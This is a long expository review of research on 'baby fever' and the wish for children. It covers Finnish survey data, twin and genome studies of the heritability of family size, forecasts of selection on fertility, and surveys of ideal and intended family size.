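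The scores are separate, so a low score for negative exposure does not imply a high one for positive exposure. Some people saw mainly the good side of babies and wanted one, and others saw mainly the bad side and did not. Another group scored high on both and felt torn. A person can therefore long for a baby and also recoil from what having one would involve. A single question about how much someone wants children would not show that conflict.

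Gary Brase said that neither gender roles nor misplaced nurturance had received much support as the main force behind baby fever. The statements in the scale make this hard to accept for nurturance. The first example in the table, in which a person cuddles someone else's baby and then wants her own, fits the nurturance explanation almost exactly. The Brases also found that positive exposure to babies consistently predicted how much people wanted one, as that explanation would lead us to expect.

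The wording creates another problem, because all ten statements about positive exposure end with the person wanting a baby or a child. Anyone who badly wants a baby will agree with most of them, whether or not baby clothes or pregnant women prompted the wish. The link between this score and the wish for a baby is therefore partly built into the questions. Buckels and Schaller's questionnaire on parental care is more informative because it measures tenderness towards children separately from the wish to have one.

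Gary Brase used the scale again in a 2016 study of how positive and negative attitudes towards children relate to people's intentions to have them. Marhenke and Imhoff developed another questionnaire in *Different Facets of Attitudes Towards Having Children*, in two studies with 445 participants. They too argued that attitudes to having children are more complex than being for or against it.

### Baby longing among Finnish women and men

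Anna Rotkirch and her colleagues have studied baby fever in Finland, where the word for it, *vauvakuume*, is part of everyday speech. In a 2007 study she drew on Finnish women's written accounts of their own longing. Some described a strong physical feeling that came unexpectedly and upset their plans. These accounts are good evidence of what the feeling is like but not of how common it is, because women who never felt it had little reason to write.

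Caplan's *Baby Fever* (Econlib, 2010) describes a Finnish survey of 1,560 people, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Psychology*, that asked whether they had felt a strong wish for a child of their own. More than two-thirds of women in their twenties had, compared with less than half of men. Among people in their thirties, 14 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men had never felt it. Women were more than three times as likely as men to say they felt it often.

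Caplan notes that men and women in many countries want nearly the same number of children, but concludes that women want them more strongly. He suggests that most men would give up having children if offered enough in return, and most women would not. The survey cannot support this suggestion because people reported how often they had felt a strong wish for a child, not how much they would sacrifice for one. A man who felt that wish once may have felt it as strongly as a woman who felt it many times.

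The Finnish question also differs from the Brases' question about the feel and smell of an infant. A couple who calmly but firmly want a family could report a strong wish for a child without ever having felt a bodily craving. The Finnish figures therefore probably overstate baby fever in the narrow sense. They are better evidence on whether people want children before they have any, because they record a wish for a child of one's own, which holding someone else's baby would not satisfy.

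Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues (2012), in *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, used Finnish surveys to find out when men feel this longing and whether it leads to births. They placed it within a common model of how people come to have children, in which lasting traits shape desires, desires lead to intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Men's longing was most often a desire that came before they tried for a baby. A small minority first felt it in their youth. But about one man in three said he first felt it when he and his partner were already trying to conceive.

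For those men, the longing cannot explain the decision to try. It may have grown out of that decision, as people often want something more once they have committed to getting it. Rotkirch and colleagues suggest that men's longing may help to keep a couple trying and prepare the man for fatherhood. Either role would be less important than the one in the direct-desire account, where the longing leads people to have a child.

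Men's longing was unrelated to their income or education, but it was associated with their marital status, the number of partners they had lived with or married, and their plans to have children. Men were less likely than women to say that the longing had led to a child. Rotkirch and colleagues conclude that women's longing affects what a couple does slightly more than men's does, especially when the couple already have children. If so, a stronger longing could lead women to have more children, as an evolved desire must have done at some point in order to spread. But the evidence is people's own explanations of their births, which they may have arrived at afterwards.

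### What sets it off

Väestöliitto, the family federation where Rotkirch works, runs a regular survey called the Family Barometer. Its *Family barometer questionnaire 2023* (2024) includes three questions on baby fever. Respondents say whether they have never felt it, felt it one to three times or felt it many times. Those who have felt it say whether they had a child because of it and when in their lives it came. The options for when it came include falling in love, a friend or relative having a child, meeting a partner's children, a miscarriage or abortion, a life crisis and no specific point.

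Rotkirch reports that in every survey year, most respondents first felt the longing for a baby while trying to conceive, in their youth, or in no particular situation. About one in seven first felt it when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a baby. Rotkirch takes the answers that named no particular situation as a sign of hormones, personality and bodily signals that people do not notice or cannot remember.

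These answers are hard to explain by the nurture account alone. If the longing came only from contact with babies, most people should trace it to someone's baby, but only about one in seven do. Falling in love is especially hard to explain this way, since it involves no infant. But a respondent of 55 may be trying to remember how she felt at 25, and the occasion she remembers most easily may not be the cause. Someone whose longing came from looking after younger cousins in her teens might well answer only that she had wanted children since adolescence.

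Experiments avoid the problem of memory. In a 2022 experiment by Katherine Nelson-Coffey and Lisa Cavanaugh, young adults who saw positive images of parents with children reported a stronger longing for a baby of their own than control groups did. Rotkirch writes that the effect came largely from the empathy the pictures aroused. Because the researchers decided who saw which pictures, the pictures must have caused the difference, not an earlier wish for children. This is better evidence for the nurture account than the Brases' scale, but the direct-desire account also predicts the result if the sight of happy families is one of the signals that an evolved desire responds to.

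The experiment measured what people reported after looking at pictures, and a short-lived longing would have little effect on the birth rate. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Pictures of happy parents show people enjoying parenthood as well as a cute baby, so they may have changed what participants expected their own lives with children to be like.

In 2014, Adair and colleagues, including Gary Brase, analysed Twitter posts with the hashtag "babyfever". Women wrote most of the posts, and most were cheerful. Most of the cheerful ones seemed to be about meeting a baby or seeing a picture of one. A minority of posts expressed jealousy, envy or regret, and only women wrote these, especially women who were not in committed relationships. Rotkirch sees signs of competition between women in the envious posts, but a simpler explanation is that these women wanted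 a baby and had no partner to have one with. However, people who use the hashtag have already decided that they have baby fever, and they are more likely to post about a baby they have just met than about a longing with no obvious trigger.

A Chinese study from 2024 found that people who watched more baby videos online had a stronger desire for children. Rotkirch points out that this is probably mainly because wanting children leads people to watch such videos. But some viewers told the researchers that seeing happy young families had made them appreciate the benefits of parenthood in new ways and want a child more.

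Births also tend to cluster among friends, siblings, neighbours and colleagues. Friends resemble one another and often marry and settle down at similar ages, so some of this clustering would happen without any influence. Nicoletta Balbo and Nicola Barban's 2014 study of young Americans found that a woman's chance of having a first child rose after a friend had a baby, peaked about two years later and then fell. Lasting similarity between friends would not by itself produce that rise and fall, so this pattern is more convincing evidence of influence than clustering alone.

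Even so, a friend's baby can influence a couple without giving either of them baby fever. They can see how parenthood would change a life like theirs, and Rotkirch argues that friends with similar jobs and values are the best guide to this. They can also expect company and advice from the new parents, and having a baby may come to seem the normal next step. Some couples may have a child sooner than they otherwise would, without having more children in the end.

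### Reproductive cues and fertility anxiety

Rotkirch's idea of reproductive cues covers many of these triggers. A reproductive cue is a signal in a person's surroundings that this is a good or bad time to have a child. The term comes from life history research, the evolutionary study of how living things divide their time and energy between growing, mating and raising young. Rotkirch counts baby fever itself as one of the pulls towards having a child, alongside cues such as a loving relationship. This idea resembles the Brases' explanation of baby fever as an adaptation for timing births, but it covers much more than a feeling.

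Some of the cues are physical. A woman with very little body fat stops menstruating, which prevents pregnancy when food is short, and psychological stress can make a pregnancy less likely to end in a live birth. Rotkirch also lists institutional cues that had no equivalent in the distant past. Employers and schools reward people who put off having children, and egg freezing can make it seem that there is no hurry.

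The physical cues have the best support, but they affect fertility without acting through the desire for a child. A woman whose periods stop because she is underfed may want a baby as much as before. Rotkirch's scheme is also hard to test, because the same event could affect births in different ways. A pandemic might reduce births by causing stress, bring them forward by making life seem short, or delay them while couples wait for better times, and she acknowledges that this complicates the matter considerably. To test the scheme, researchers would have to predict which groups will respond in which way.

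Rotkirch contrasts baby fever with fertility anxiety, a term from recent Chinese research. The term covers fear of pregnancy and birth, worries about a mother's mental health, concern about unequal treatment and lack of support, and fear of losing one's looks, freedom or sense of self. In 2025, Woodthorp and Gray found similar themes in TikTok videos with tags such as "childfree". People in the videos said that parenthood no longer appealed to them, that pregnancy and labour damage the body, and that children take up free time. Some said they had no urge to have children.

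If Burley is right that fear of childbirth shaped the evolution of human ovulation, part of this anxiety is very old, though worries about careers and online image are clearly newer. Rotkirch suggests that talk about the toll of motherhood grew stronger as social media spread and births fell during the 2010s. Videos tagged "childfree" cannot show how common such feelings are, because people who want children seldom use the tag. Posts about baby fever are skewed in the same way, since people with no interest in babies seldom write them.

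The Brases' results suggest that fertility anxiety is more than a lack of baby fever, because their participants could score high on both the attractions and the drawbacks of having a baby. Their scale covers only part of the anxiety, because it includes statements about money, career, freedom and crying infants but none about fear of pregnancy or birth. If longing and anxiety are separate, births could fall because people had become more afraid, even if they longed for babies as much as before.

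### Why fewer Finns report baby fever

Reported longing also fell in Finland, where, according to Rotkirch, a much smaller share of people said they had ever felt baby fever in the 2023 Family Barometer than in 2007. Respondents answered the later survey in August 2022, about fifteen years after the earlier one (Sorsa 2023, *Perhebarometrin julkaisutilaisuus 21.11.2023*). Over that period, the average number of children Finns considered ideal for themselves also fell, from 2.45 to 2.0 (Väestöliitto 2023, *Perhebarometri 2022 julkaisutilaisuus*). Finland's total fertility rate dropped from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.25 in 2024.

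Fifteen years is about half a human generation, so genetic change cannot explain the fall. Either people's surroundings changed, or people became less willing to report the longing.

The wording of the question suggests that reporting explains part of the fall. Anyone who had felt baby fever by 2007 should still have said yes in 2022, so if people answered accurately, the share saying yes within a generation could only rise. Rotkirch's figures on triggers cover people aged 20 to 59. Those aged 35 to 59 in 2022 were already adults under 45 in 2007, so the whole fall would have to come from people under 35, who make up a little over a third of the age range. To lower the overall share by 15 percentage points, for example, they would have to be at least 40 points less likely to report baby fever than the people who had left the age range since 2007. A difference that large is possible, but it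 is more likely that some older people also answered differently, perhaps because the term had come to sound old-fashioned or extreme, or that the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

If part of the fall is real, each account can explain it. On the social-norm account, Finns stopped learning that they ought to want children. On the nurture account, people met fewer babies as births declined. On the direct-desire account, people still had the evolved capacity for baby fever, but fewer had the stable relationship or secure prospects that set it off. The decline in births could also have caused the decline in longing, because many people first feel baby fever while trying to conceive, and fewer would feel it if fewer tried.

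Fewer people reported baby fever in the later survey, but Rotkirch found that the relative importance of its triggers was about the same. If the main cause of the decline had been that friends and relatives were having fewer babies, their babies should have become a less important trigger relative to the others. If it had been fewer attempts to conceive, a smaller share of people should have first felt baby fever while trying to conceive. An influence that weakened the longing in every situation, or made people less willing to call it baby fever, fits the stable pattern better. This comparison is rough because many people eligible for the later survey belonged to the same generations as those in the earlier one and had the same experiences to report. A better test would measure directly how much contact young adults have with babies, but Rotkirch knows of no study that has tracked how this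 has changed in an urban society.

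## Is the wish for children inherited, and is selection strengthening it?

Reported baby fever in Finland declined too fast for genetic change to explain it. Genes could still partly explain why, within one generation, some people long for a child from adolescence and others never do. If genes do play a part, and people with a stronger wish for children have more children, the wish should become more common now that contraception lets people choose whether to have them.

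Researchers usually study this question through heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Heritability does not measure whether a trait evolved in humans. Genes build five fingers on almost every human hand, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero, because most people with fewer than five lost them in accidents. If everyone inherited an equally strong wish for children, its heritability would be zero. Twin and DNA studies can therefore show whether there are inherited differences that selection could act on today, but they are not enough by themselves to choose between the direct-desire account and its rivals.

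### How twins separate genes from upbringing

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher made an early estimate of how much genes affect family size, using the family sizes of about 2,000 British aristocrats. The correlation between the number of children that parents had and the number their own children had was 0.20. Parents and children share half their genes, so Fisher doubled the correlation and concluded that genes accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in family size. The doubling works only if nothing else makes families alike, but parents also pass on religion, money and opinions about how large a family should be.

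Comparing twins can avoid this problem. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people, and both kinds grow up together. If *h²* (heritability) is the share of the differences due to genes and *c²* is the share due to a common upbringing, the correlation should be *h²* + *c²* between identical twins and ½*h²* + *c²* between fraternal twins. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½*h²*, so heritability is twice the gap between the two correlations.

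*Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues, 2001) applied the method to Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959. *The Biodemography of Fertility* (Mills and Tropf, 2015) gives the correlations in number of children as about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins.

- Genes: 2 × (0.30 − 0.13) = 0.34
- Common upbringing: 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04, which in practice means zero
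- Everything else, including partners, chance and errors in the data: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

A fuller statistical model put heritability at about 30 per cent for both sexes. In the studies that Mills and Tropf review, heritability estimates for number of children range from 24 to 43 per cent among women and 24 to 28 per cent among men. Surprisingly, sharing a childhood home appeared to do nothing to make twins' family sizes more alike.

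Twin studies assume that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. Rutter (2003), in *Genetic Influences on Fertility*, calls this the most important assumption of the twin design and thinks it often fails. Dressing identical twins alike does not matter, because clothes do not affect family size, but parents also treat identical twins more alike in hostility and criticism. Hostility makes antisocial behaviour more likely, and antisocial people tend to have children earlier and to have more of them, so some of what looks genetic would be environmental. Rutter expects the error to be modest, perhaps raising a true heritability of 30 per cent to an estimate of 40.

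The twin method may have a further problem specific to fertility. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites research showing that siblings' behaviour affects a person's chance of becoming a teenage parent. If identical twins are closer to each other than fraternal twins are, a baby born to one may prompt the other to have one too, and the twin method would count that influence as genetic. However, Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, cite studies of twins who were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. These twins generally resembled each other as much as their real genetic relationship predicted, which suggests that being treated as identical adds little to twins' resemblance.

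### Danish families since 1870

Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born from 1870 onward and found that genes influenced family size more in some generations than in others. Genes accounted for about 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in family size among women born between 1880 and 1890 and among those born after 1955, but for much less among women born before 1880 or between 1890 and 1955. Genes generally influenced men's family size less than women's, and upbringing influenced it more.

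Women born in the 1880s had their children as Danish couples were beginning to limit births within marriage, while those born after 1955 grew up with the Pill. Kohler and colleagues concluded that the relevant genes mainly affect people's motives for having children, and that these motives affect family size only when people can choose it. Inherited differences can therefore start to affect family size without any genetic change. Two women in 1850 might have inherited different desires for a large family and still had seven children each. If their granddaughters differed in the same way and could control their fertility, one might have two children and the other five. The sociologist Richard Udry had predicted such a pattern in 1996, arguing that biological dispositions matter more when norms about marriage and births are loose.

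This would be important evidence that people inherit differences in how much they want children, but Hobcraft has several objections. The register dates from 1954, when people born in 1870 would have been 84, so some of the information came from a surviving twin or another relative. The family sizes recorded for the earliest generations look too small to be typical of Denmark. There were only about 600 pairs of each sex born between 1870 and 1889. If a third of them were identical, the standard error of a heritability estimate from all of them would be about 16 percentage points, so a result of 40 per cent would be compatible with anything from about 8 to 72 per cent. An estimate for women born in the 1880s would be less precise, because they were only some of these pairs.

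Kohler and colleagues also smoothed their estimates, so that each year's figure drew mostly on the seven years around it. Hobcraft notes that this could make one unusual year look like a decade-long rise. He also found it suspicious that the shares attributed to genes and to upbringing moved in almost exactly opposite directions. The model has to divide the twins' resemblance between the two, and small changes in the correlations can shift a large amount from one to the other. In a related Danish study of early childbearing, upbringing accounted for half of the differences among women born between 1945 and 1952 and genes for none, while among those born between 1962 and 1968, genes accounted for half and upbringing for none.

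The results for men are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. If choice brought out inherited motives, it should have done so in husbands as well as wives, but the genetic share among men born in the 1880s fell, if anything, to zero or below. Among men born between 1870 and 1889, fraternal twins were even more alike than identical twins, which should not happen if the model is right. Kohler and colleagues answered that women must have had more say in decisions about births. Hobcraft replied that this does not explain why women born in the 1880s would have had a power that women born in the 1890s lacked.

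Later evidence gives some support to the idea but not to the Danish dates. A study of 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870 in the Dutch province of Zeeland found that heritability rose as birth rates began to fall, especially among women in towns and in areas with a liberal religious climate. This fits Udry's prediction and rests on much more data than the Danish register offers. However, Kohler and Christensen's *Genetic influences on fertility behavior* (2000) found signs of genetic influence among Danish men born in the early twentieth century, between the two peaks, and heritability was 24 per cent in both sexes among Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929. Rutter is sceptical of such trends in general, because studies of schooling and smoking have found heritability rising in one sex and not the other for no apparent reason. The evidence that genes affect family size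 in modern populations is fairly strong, since it comes from several countries, but it is much less certain that their influence suddenly appeared in the 1880s.

### Measuring the motive itself

None of these figures shows that the genes act through a wish for children. To test this, Kohler and colleagues asked twins in 1994 how old they had been when they first tried to have a child. A couple's first attempt depends on a decision, whereas the number of children also depends on how easily they conceive. Rodgers and colleagues estimated the heritability of age at first attempt at 52 per cent among women and 35 per cent among men, higher than that of the number of children.

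But only about 10 per cent of the genetic variation in number of children was shared with the genetic variation in the age at which people first tried for a child. Since genes accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in family size, the genes that also affected when people first tried accounted for about 3 per cent of them. Age at first attempt is a rough measure of desire. Someone who has always wanted three children may not meet a suitable partner until 35, and someone with no strong wish for children may start at 23 because her friends have. Hobcraft adds that people may misremember when they began trying.

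The psychologist Warren Miller, who developed the model mentioned earlier that traces births back through intentions and desires to lasting traits, has measured motives more directly. His questionnaires separately score positive motivation (the appeal of having children) and negative motivation (the appeal of avoiding it). Miller and his colleagues found both to be significantly heritable, which suggests that genes influence each side of the mixed feelings the Brases described.

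In *Biodemographic Modeling of the Links Between Fertility Motivation and Fertility Outcomes* (2010), Miller, Bard and colleagues tested whether inherited motives lead to births. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a sample of Americans since 1979. Many respondents are siblings or cousins, so researchers can compare relatives of different degrees. The respondents said how many children they wanted, and the survey later recorded how many they had. Mills and Tropf report as the main result that genes affected how many children people wanted, which in turn affected when they had their next child and how many they eventually had. Miller and colleagues found no genetic influence on when people intended to have a child or on how much education they planned to get.

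This is the best available evidence for an inherited difference in wanting children, because people stated the desire before the births it was supposed to explain. It is weaker than a study of a large twin register would be. Hobcraft complained that researchers in earlier work on the same survey were often unsure how respondents were related and could not always tell which twins were identical. The genes that affect how many children people want also may not work by making them long for children. Miller and colleagues linked the genetic effects to attitudes about the roles of men and women, so people may partly inherit a liking for tradition that leads them to want the family their society admires. That could be consistent with the social-norm account.

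### What DNA studies add

Researchers can look for genetic influence without twins by comparing the DNA of people who are not closely related. If pairs who are slightly more alike genetically also have more similar family sizes, genes probably play a part. In a study of women in Britain and the Netherlands published in 2015, common genetic variants accounted for 10 per cent of the differences in number of children and 15 per cent of the differences in age at first birth. The figure for number of children is about a third of the twin estimate. The DNA method misses rare variants, while twin studies may count some shared experience as genetic, so the true share could lie between the two.

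A genome-wide association study tests millions of common variants one at a time to find those linked to a trait. Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, describe how these studies have grown. In 2016 Nicola Barban and colleagues found 12 places in the genome linked to age at first birth or number of children, using data on about 238,000 people for age at first birth and almost 330,000 for number of children. In 2021 Melinda Mills and colleagues studied about 540,000 people and found almost 100 places linked to age at first birth and about 300 linked to age at first sex. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues reported 43 places linked to number of children or childlessness, using data on about 717,000 people for number of children.

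A polygenic score is the sum of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. These scores predict far less than heritability estimates from twin studies would suggest.

| Method | Number of children | Age at first birth |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | 24–43% of differences among women | 0–35% among women |
| Common variants, taken together | 10% among women | 15% among women |
| Polygenic score from the 2016 study | About 0.2% | About 1% among women |

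Scores from the 2021 study explain up to 6 per cent of the differences in some reproductive traits, and larger samples should raise this figure. One reason it is low may be that genes influence fertility differently in different places. When researchers pooled data from six countries and several generations, they lost about 75 per cent of the genetic effect on number of children, but none of the effect on height. This would be expected if the genes act through choices that depend on local circumstances, but it does not show that those choices are about wanting children.

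Some of the variants act through reproductive biology. Those linked in 2016 to age at first birth were also linked to the ages at which girls began to menstruate, boys' voices broke and women reached menopause, and some of the genes were already known to affect fertility. Christensen, Kohler and colleagues (2003), in *The correlation of fecundability among twins*, note that many rare genetic conditions affect how easily people conceive, though the effect of common genetic differences is less clear. The size of this biological effect is uncertain. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* points out that research on populations without contraception has found no inheritance of the ability to conceive, although that ability should have mattered most there.

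Genes could also affect how many children people have through schooling. Among Finnish twins born in the 1950s, women with more education were less likely to have children and men with more education were more likely to, and in both sexes the link was largely genetic. A gene that keeps people in education could therefore reduce births among women and raise them among men without changing anyone's wish for a child. The evidence on timing is less consistent. Behrman, Petersen and colleagues studied an older generation of Danish twin sisters and found that women with more education had their first child later, but the difference was between families, not between sisters in the same family, which points to upbringing.

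People may also have children because they take risks. Hobcraft notes that risk-taking is partly genetic and is associated with early sex, early partnerships and careless use of contraception. The title of the 2021 study describes its variants as "linked to externalising behaviour", a term that covers impulsive and rule-breaking conduct. People who inherit this tendency may have more children than average without wanting more. American mothers' reports of unwanted births are consistent with such an effect, which would be a modern version of the indirect-motive account.

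### Will people who want children come to predominate?

Lonnie Aarssen, whose theory of legacy and leisure drives was discussed earlier, has predicted that evolution will end the current wave of childlessness. According to *Is there really a 'mommy' gene in women?* (2007), a Queen's University news release, he reasons that women who prefer careers and holidays to children will leave no descendants, so any genes behind that preference will disappear. He expects the desire for marriage and children to grow stronger in both sexes "within the next few generations".

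One objection, suggested by Fisher's work, is that selection should use up the inherited variation in fertility. Selection acts fastest on the traits that most affect how many descendants people leave, so after enough generations in stable conditions, nearly everyone should carry the versions of genes that give the highest fertility, and heritability should be close to zero. Many researchers therefore long assumed that the genetics of family size was not worth studying. In practice some variation always remains, because new mutations arise and complex traits depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect.

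The argument applies only while conditions stay the same. If the indirect-motive account is right, wanting children seldom affected fitness before reliable contraception, so inherited differences in the wish could build up, and selection can act on them now that people can choose. We would therefore expect heritable differences in wanting children under that account. Such differences are harder to reconcile with a strong, uniform desire that selection perfected long ago, but they are compatible with a moderate desire that varied between people.

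A rough calculation shows how fast selection could work. Suppose adults have 1.8 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. People with large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child's parents had 1.8 + 1.5/1.8, or about 2.6 children, which is 0.8 more than the average adult of their generation. If genes account for 10 per cent of the differences in family size, as the DNA studies suggest, the next generation should have about 0.08 more children each. With the twin estimate of 30 per cent, the rise is 0.25. Finland's total fertility rate fell by 0.62 between 2010 and 2024. Selection would take about seven generations to make up that loss at the lower rate, or two and a half at the higher rate, provided the same genes kept the same effects throughout.

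Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this kind of reasoning into population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle at a long-run level. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their forecasts, fertility rose over time and the world's population grew larger than the United Nations had projected.

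Children can also resemble their parents because they learn from them, and selection on learned traits would at first look much like selection on genes. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). People in their model acquire ways of life from their parents and others around them, and some ways of life lead to more births than others. If the set of ways of life is fixed, fertility rises, because people from large families make up a larger share of each new generation. But if new ways of life with few children keep appearing and spreading, low fertility can last. Recent history suggests that such ways of life do keep appearing.

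Both models concern family size, and neither shows that people will want children more. Selection favours any inherited trait that leads to more births, including impatience with contraception and a dislike of studying. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that genetic variants linked to longer schooling had become slightly rarer among people born in Iceland over most of the twentieth century, because carriers had fewer children. Predicting that the wish for children will spread requires showing that it raises births more than competing inherited traits do, and Miller's research is a first step towards measuring that.

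Cultural change has also outweighed selection in recent decades. In the British and Dutch study, women with a genetic tendency to have their first child early had more children, so their genes became more common. Yet women in most industrialised countries now have their first child at about 28 or 29 on average, four or five years later than in the 1970s. Mills and Tropf attribute this mainly to education, work and contraception. They add that selection causes substantial genetic change only if it favours the same traits for many generations, and that the social conditions that determine who has more children seldom last that long.

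These forecasts depend on how closely children's family sizes follow their parents'. Mills and Tropf wrote in 2015 that the correlation within families had risen during the twentieth century, which would strengthen selection. French survey data in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* show the opposite trend. The correlation was only about 0.12 to 0.15, and it weakened from older generations to younger ones. Doubling the correlation, as Fisher would have done, puts heritability at no more than 24 to 30 per cent, even if upbringing has no effect. Growing up in a large family had less and less effect on whether French people had two children, since by then almost everyone aimed for two, but it continued to affect whether they had a third.

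## How many children do people say they want, and how firm are the answers?

Almost everyone in France came to aim for two children, which is also the most common answer in the rest of Europe and in the United States. Such wide agreement could come from an evolved desire or a learned norm. The answers are hard to use as evidence for either, because they depend on the wording of the question and change over people's lives.

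### Ideals, desires and intentions

Gallup has polled Americans on family size since 1936. It asks for "the ideal number of children for a family to have" (Carroll, *Americans*). The question is about families in general, so someone who wants no children can honestly answer "two". Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway (*Unrealized fertility in demography*, 2025) think such questions are more likely to measure norms than what people want for themselves.

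The Generations and Gender Survey, conducted mainly in European countries, includes both kinds of question. One is about the ideal number of children for a family, "generally speaking", and the other is about the number respondents personally "would like to have or would have liked to have had". The personal version comes close to measuring desired family size, though demographers usually call both answers ideals.

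Fallesen, Dommermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ideal family size with observed and forecasted completed cohort fertility*, analysed answers to both questions from about 6,900 women in Denmark and Norway. They found that Norwegian women born in 1971 gave a personal ideal about 0.04 children higher than their ideal for families in general, while for those born in 1994 the personal ideal was about 0.19 lower. The general ideal had risen while the personal one had fallen slightly, so asking only about families in general would have missed the decline.

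Questions about desires and intentions also produce different answers. The National Survey of Family Growth, a large American government survey, includes separate questions on whether a woman wants a baby (or another baby) and whether she intends to have one. Broussard (2026), in *The meaning and measurement of unrealised fertility*, compared the answers of 2,715 women aged 40 to 49. Sixteen per cent wanted a baby, but only 3.5 per cent intended to have one. About 8 per cent said it would bother them some or a great deal not to have one, so at most half of those who wanted a baby felt that way. A yes to the question about wanting a baby can therefore reflect anything from a passing thought to lasting grief.

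### Miller's sequence

In Warren Miller's model, lasting motivation leads to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. A desire becomes an intention when the person commits to acting on it, after considering money, health, other plans and a partner's wishes.

Suppose a man wants three children. His partner wants one and their flat is small, so they agree on two, but they separate after the first. A survey could accurately record him as wanting three, intending two or having one. *Fluidity in fertility timing intentions among childless men and women* (Singh, 2026) reports Miller's view that desires tend to be stable and that intentions respond more to circumstances.

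These states can differ widely. Broussard cites research by Karina Shreffler and colleagues (2016), who found that women who had experienced infertility wanted a baby more than other women did and had higher ideal family sizes, but were less likely to intend to have a baby. If people evolved a wish for children, it should show up in motivation and desire, the first steps in the sequence. A fall in the number of people who intend to have children might only mean that more people see obstacles. But researchers have much better data on ideals and intentions than on motivation, so most of the evidence on trends comes from answers that also reflect norms or obstacles.

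### The two-child answer

*Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan, 2014) combines 168 surveys of women of reproductive age in 37 European countries, conducted between 1979 and 2012. About six in ten women considered two children ideal, and the proportion was similar in every region. In countries where women had once preferred larger families, preferences had also moved towards two. *The Ideal and Reality in European Family Size*, an Institute for Family Studies article on these findings, gives the average ideal number of children as 2.5 in France, 2.2 in Poland, 2.1 in Spain and about 2 in Germany.

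Intentions could be lower than ideals as early as 1986. Sobotka (2009), in *Sub-replacement fertility intentions in Austria*, found that young Austrians that year intended to have too few children to replace their generation, although a norm of two children clearly dominated.

In the United States, Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports a July 2025 poll in which 40 per cent of adults chose two children as the ideal and 42 per cent chose three or more, with an average of 2.7. Gallup concludes that practical difficulties may explain the fall in births better than changing attitudes do. However, Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* reports that the average number of children this age group planned to have, including those already born, stayed at about 2.3 from 2002 to 2012 and then dropped to 1.8 by 2023. The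 two results are compatible because Gallup asks adults of every age about the ideal family size, while the Pew figures show what younger adults plan for themselves.

Personal ideals have also fallen in Finland, according to *Birth cohort changes in fertility ideals* (Savelieva, Nitsche and colleagues, 2021), which pooled six Family Barometer surveys from 2007 to 2018 with answers from 7,444 people aged 20 to 45. There has been a similar drop among single people in Japan. The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research asks unmarried people aged 18 to 34 who expect to marry how many children they want, and in 2021 women's average was well below two. Married couples that year still gave an ideal of 2.25.

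| Who answered | What they gave | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults (Gallup) | Ideal for a family | 3.6 in 1936 | 2.7 in 2025 |
| Americans aged 20–39 (Pew Research Center) | Children born plus children planned | 2.3 in 2012 | 1.8 in 2023 |
| American women aged 20–24 (Pew Research Center) | Children born plus children planned | 2.3 in 2012 | 1.5 in 2023 |
| Finnish women at age 30 (Savelieva and colleagues) | Ideal for oneself | 2.3, born 1970–74 | 1.8, born 1985–89 |
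| Unmarried Japanese women who expected to marry | Number wanted | 2.02 in 2015 | 1.79 in 2021 |

The recent declines in the United States and Finland come mostly from a rise in the share of people who want no children. Among American women aged 20 to 24, 93 per cent had or planned at least one child in 2012, and 66 per cent did in 2023. Dividing the averages by these shares gives about 2.5 children per woman who had or planned any in 2012 and about 2.3 in 2023. The larger share of women planning none therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the fall in the average.

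Similarly, in Finland, Savelieva and colleagues found that the ideal number of children among childless people who wanted them did not differ significantly between generations. But the share of childless people whose ideal was zero rose from 4 per cent of those born in 1975–79 to about 20 per cent of those born in 1990–94, with little difference between men and women.

This comparison is weaker because the generations were not all surveyed at the same ages. When the surveys began in 2007, people born in the late 1970s were already approaching thirty or past it, an age that those born in the early 1990s had barely reached by 2018. But neighbouring generations answered at many of the same ages, and the sharpest rise was between two of them. Among childless people born in 1980–84, 7 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women gave zero children as their ideal, against 19 and 18 per cent of those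 born in 1985–89. The surveys also moved from post in 2007 and 2008 to online, and Savelieva and colleagues suspect that the postal surveys reached slightly more family-minded people. Leaving out either postal survey made no difference, but neither check removed both.

### People who want no children

In the United States, the share of non-parents who did not want children rose from 14 to 29 per cent between 2002 and 2023, while the share who planned to have them fell from 79 to 59 per cent. The group who wanted children but could not have them was small and stayed about the same size. These figures come from Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal's analysis of seven rounds of the National Survey of Family Growth, covering 80,000 adults, as described in a university news release, *MSU study finds number of those who never want children is growing* (DeJong, 2025).

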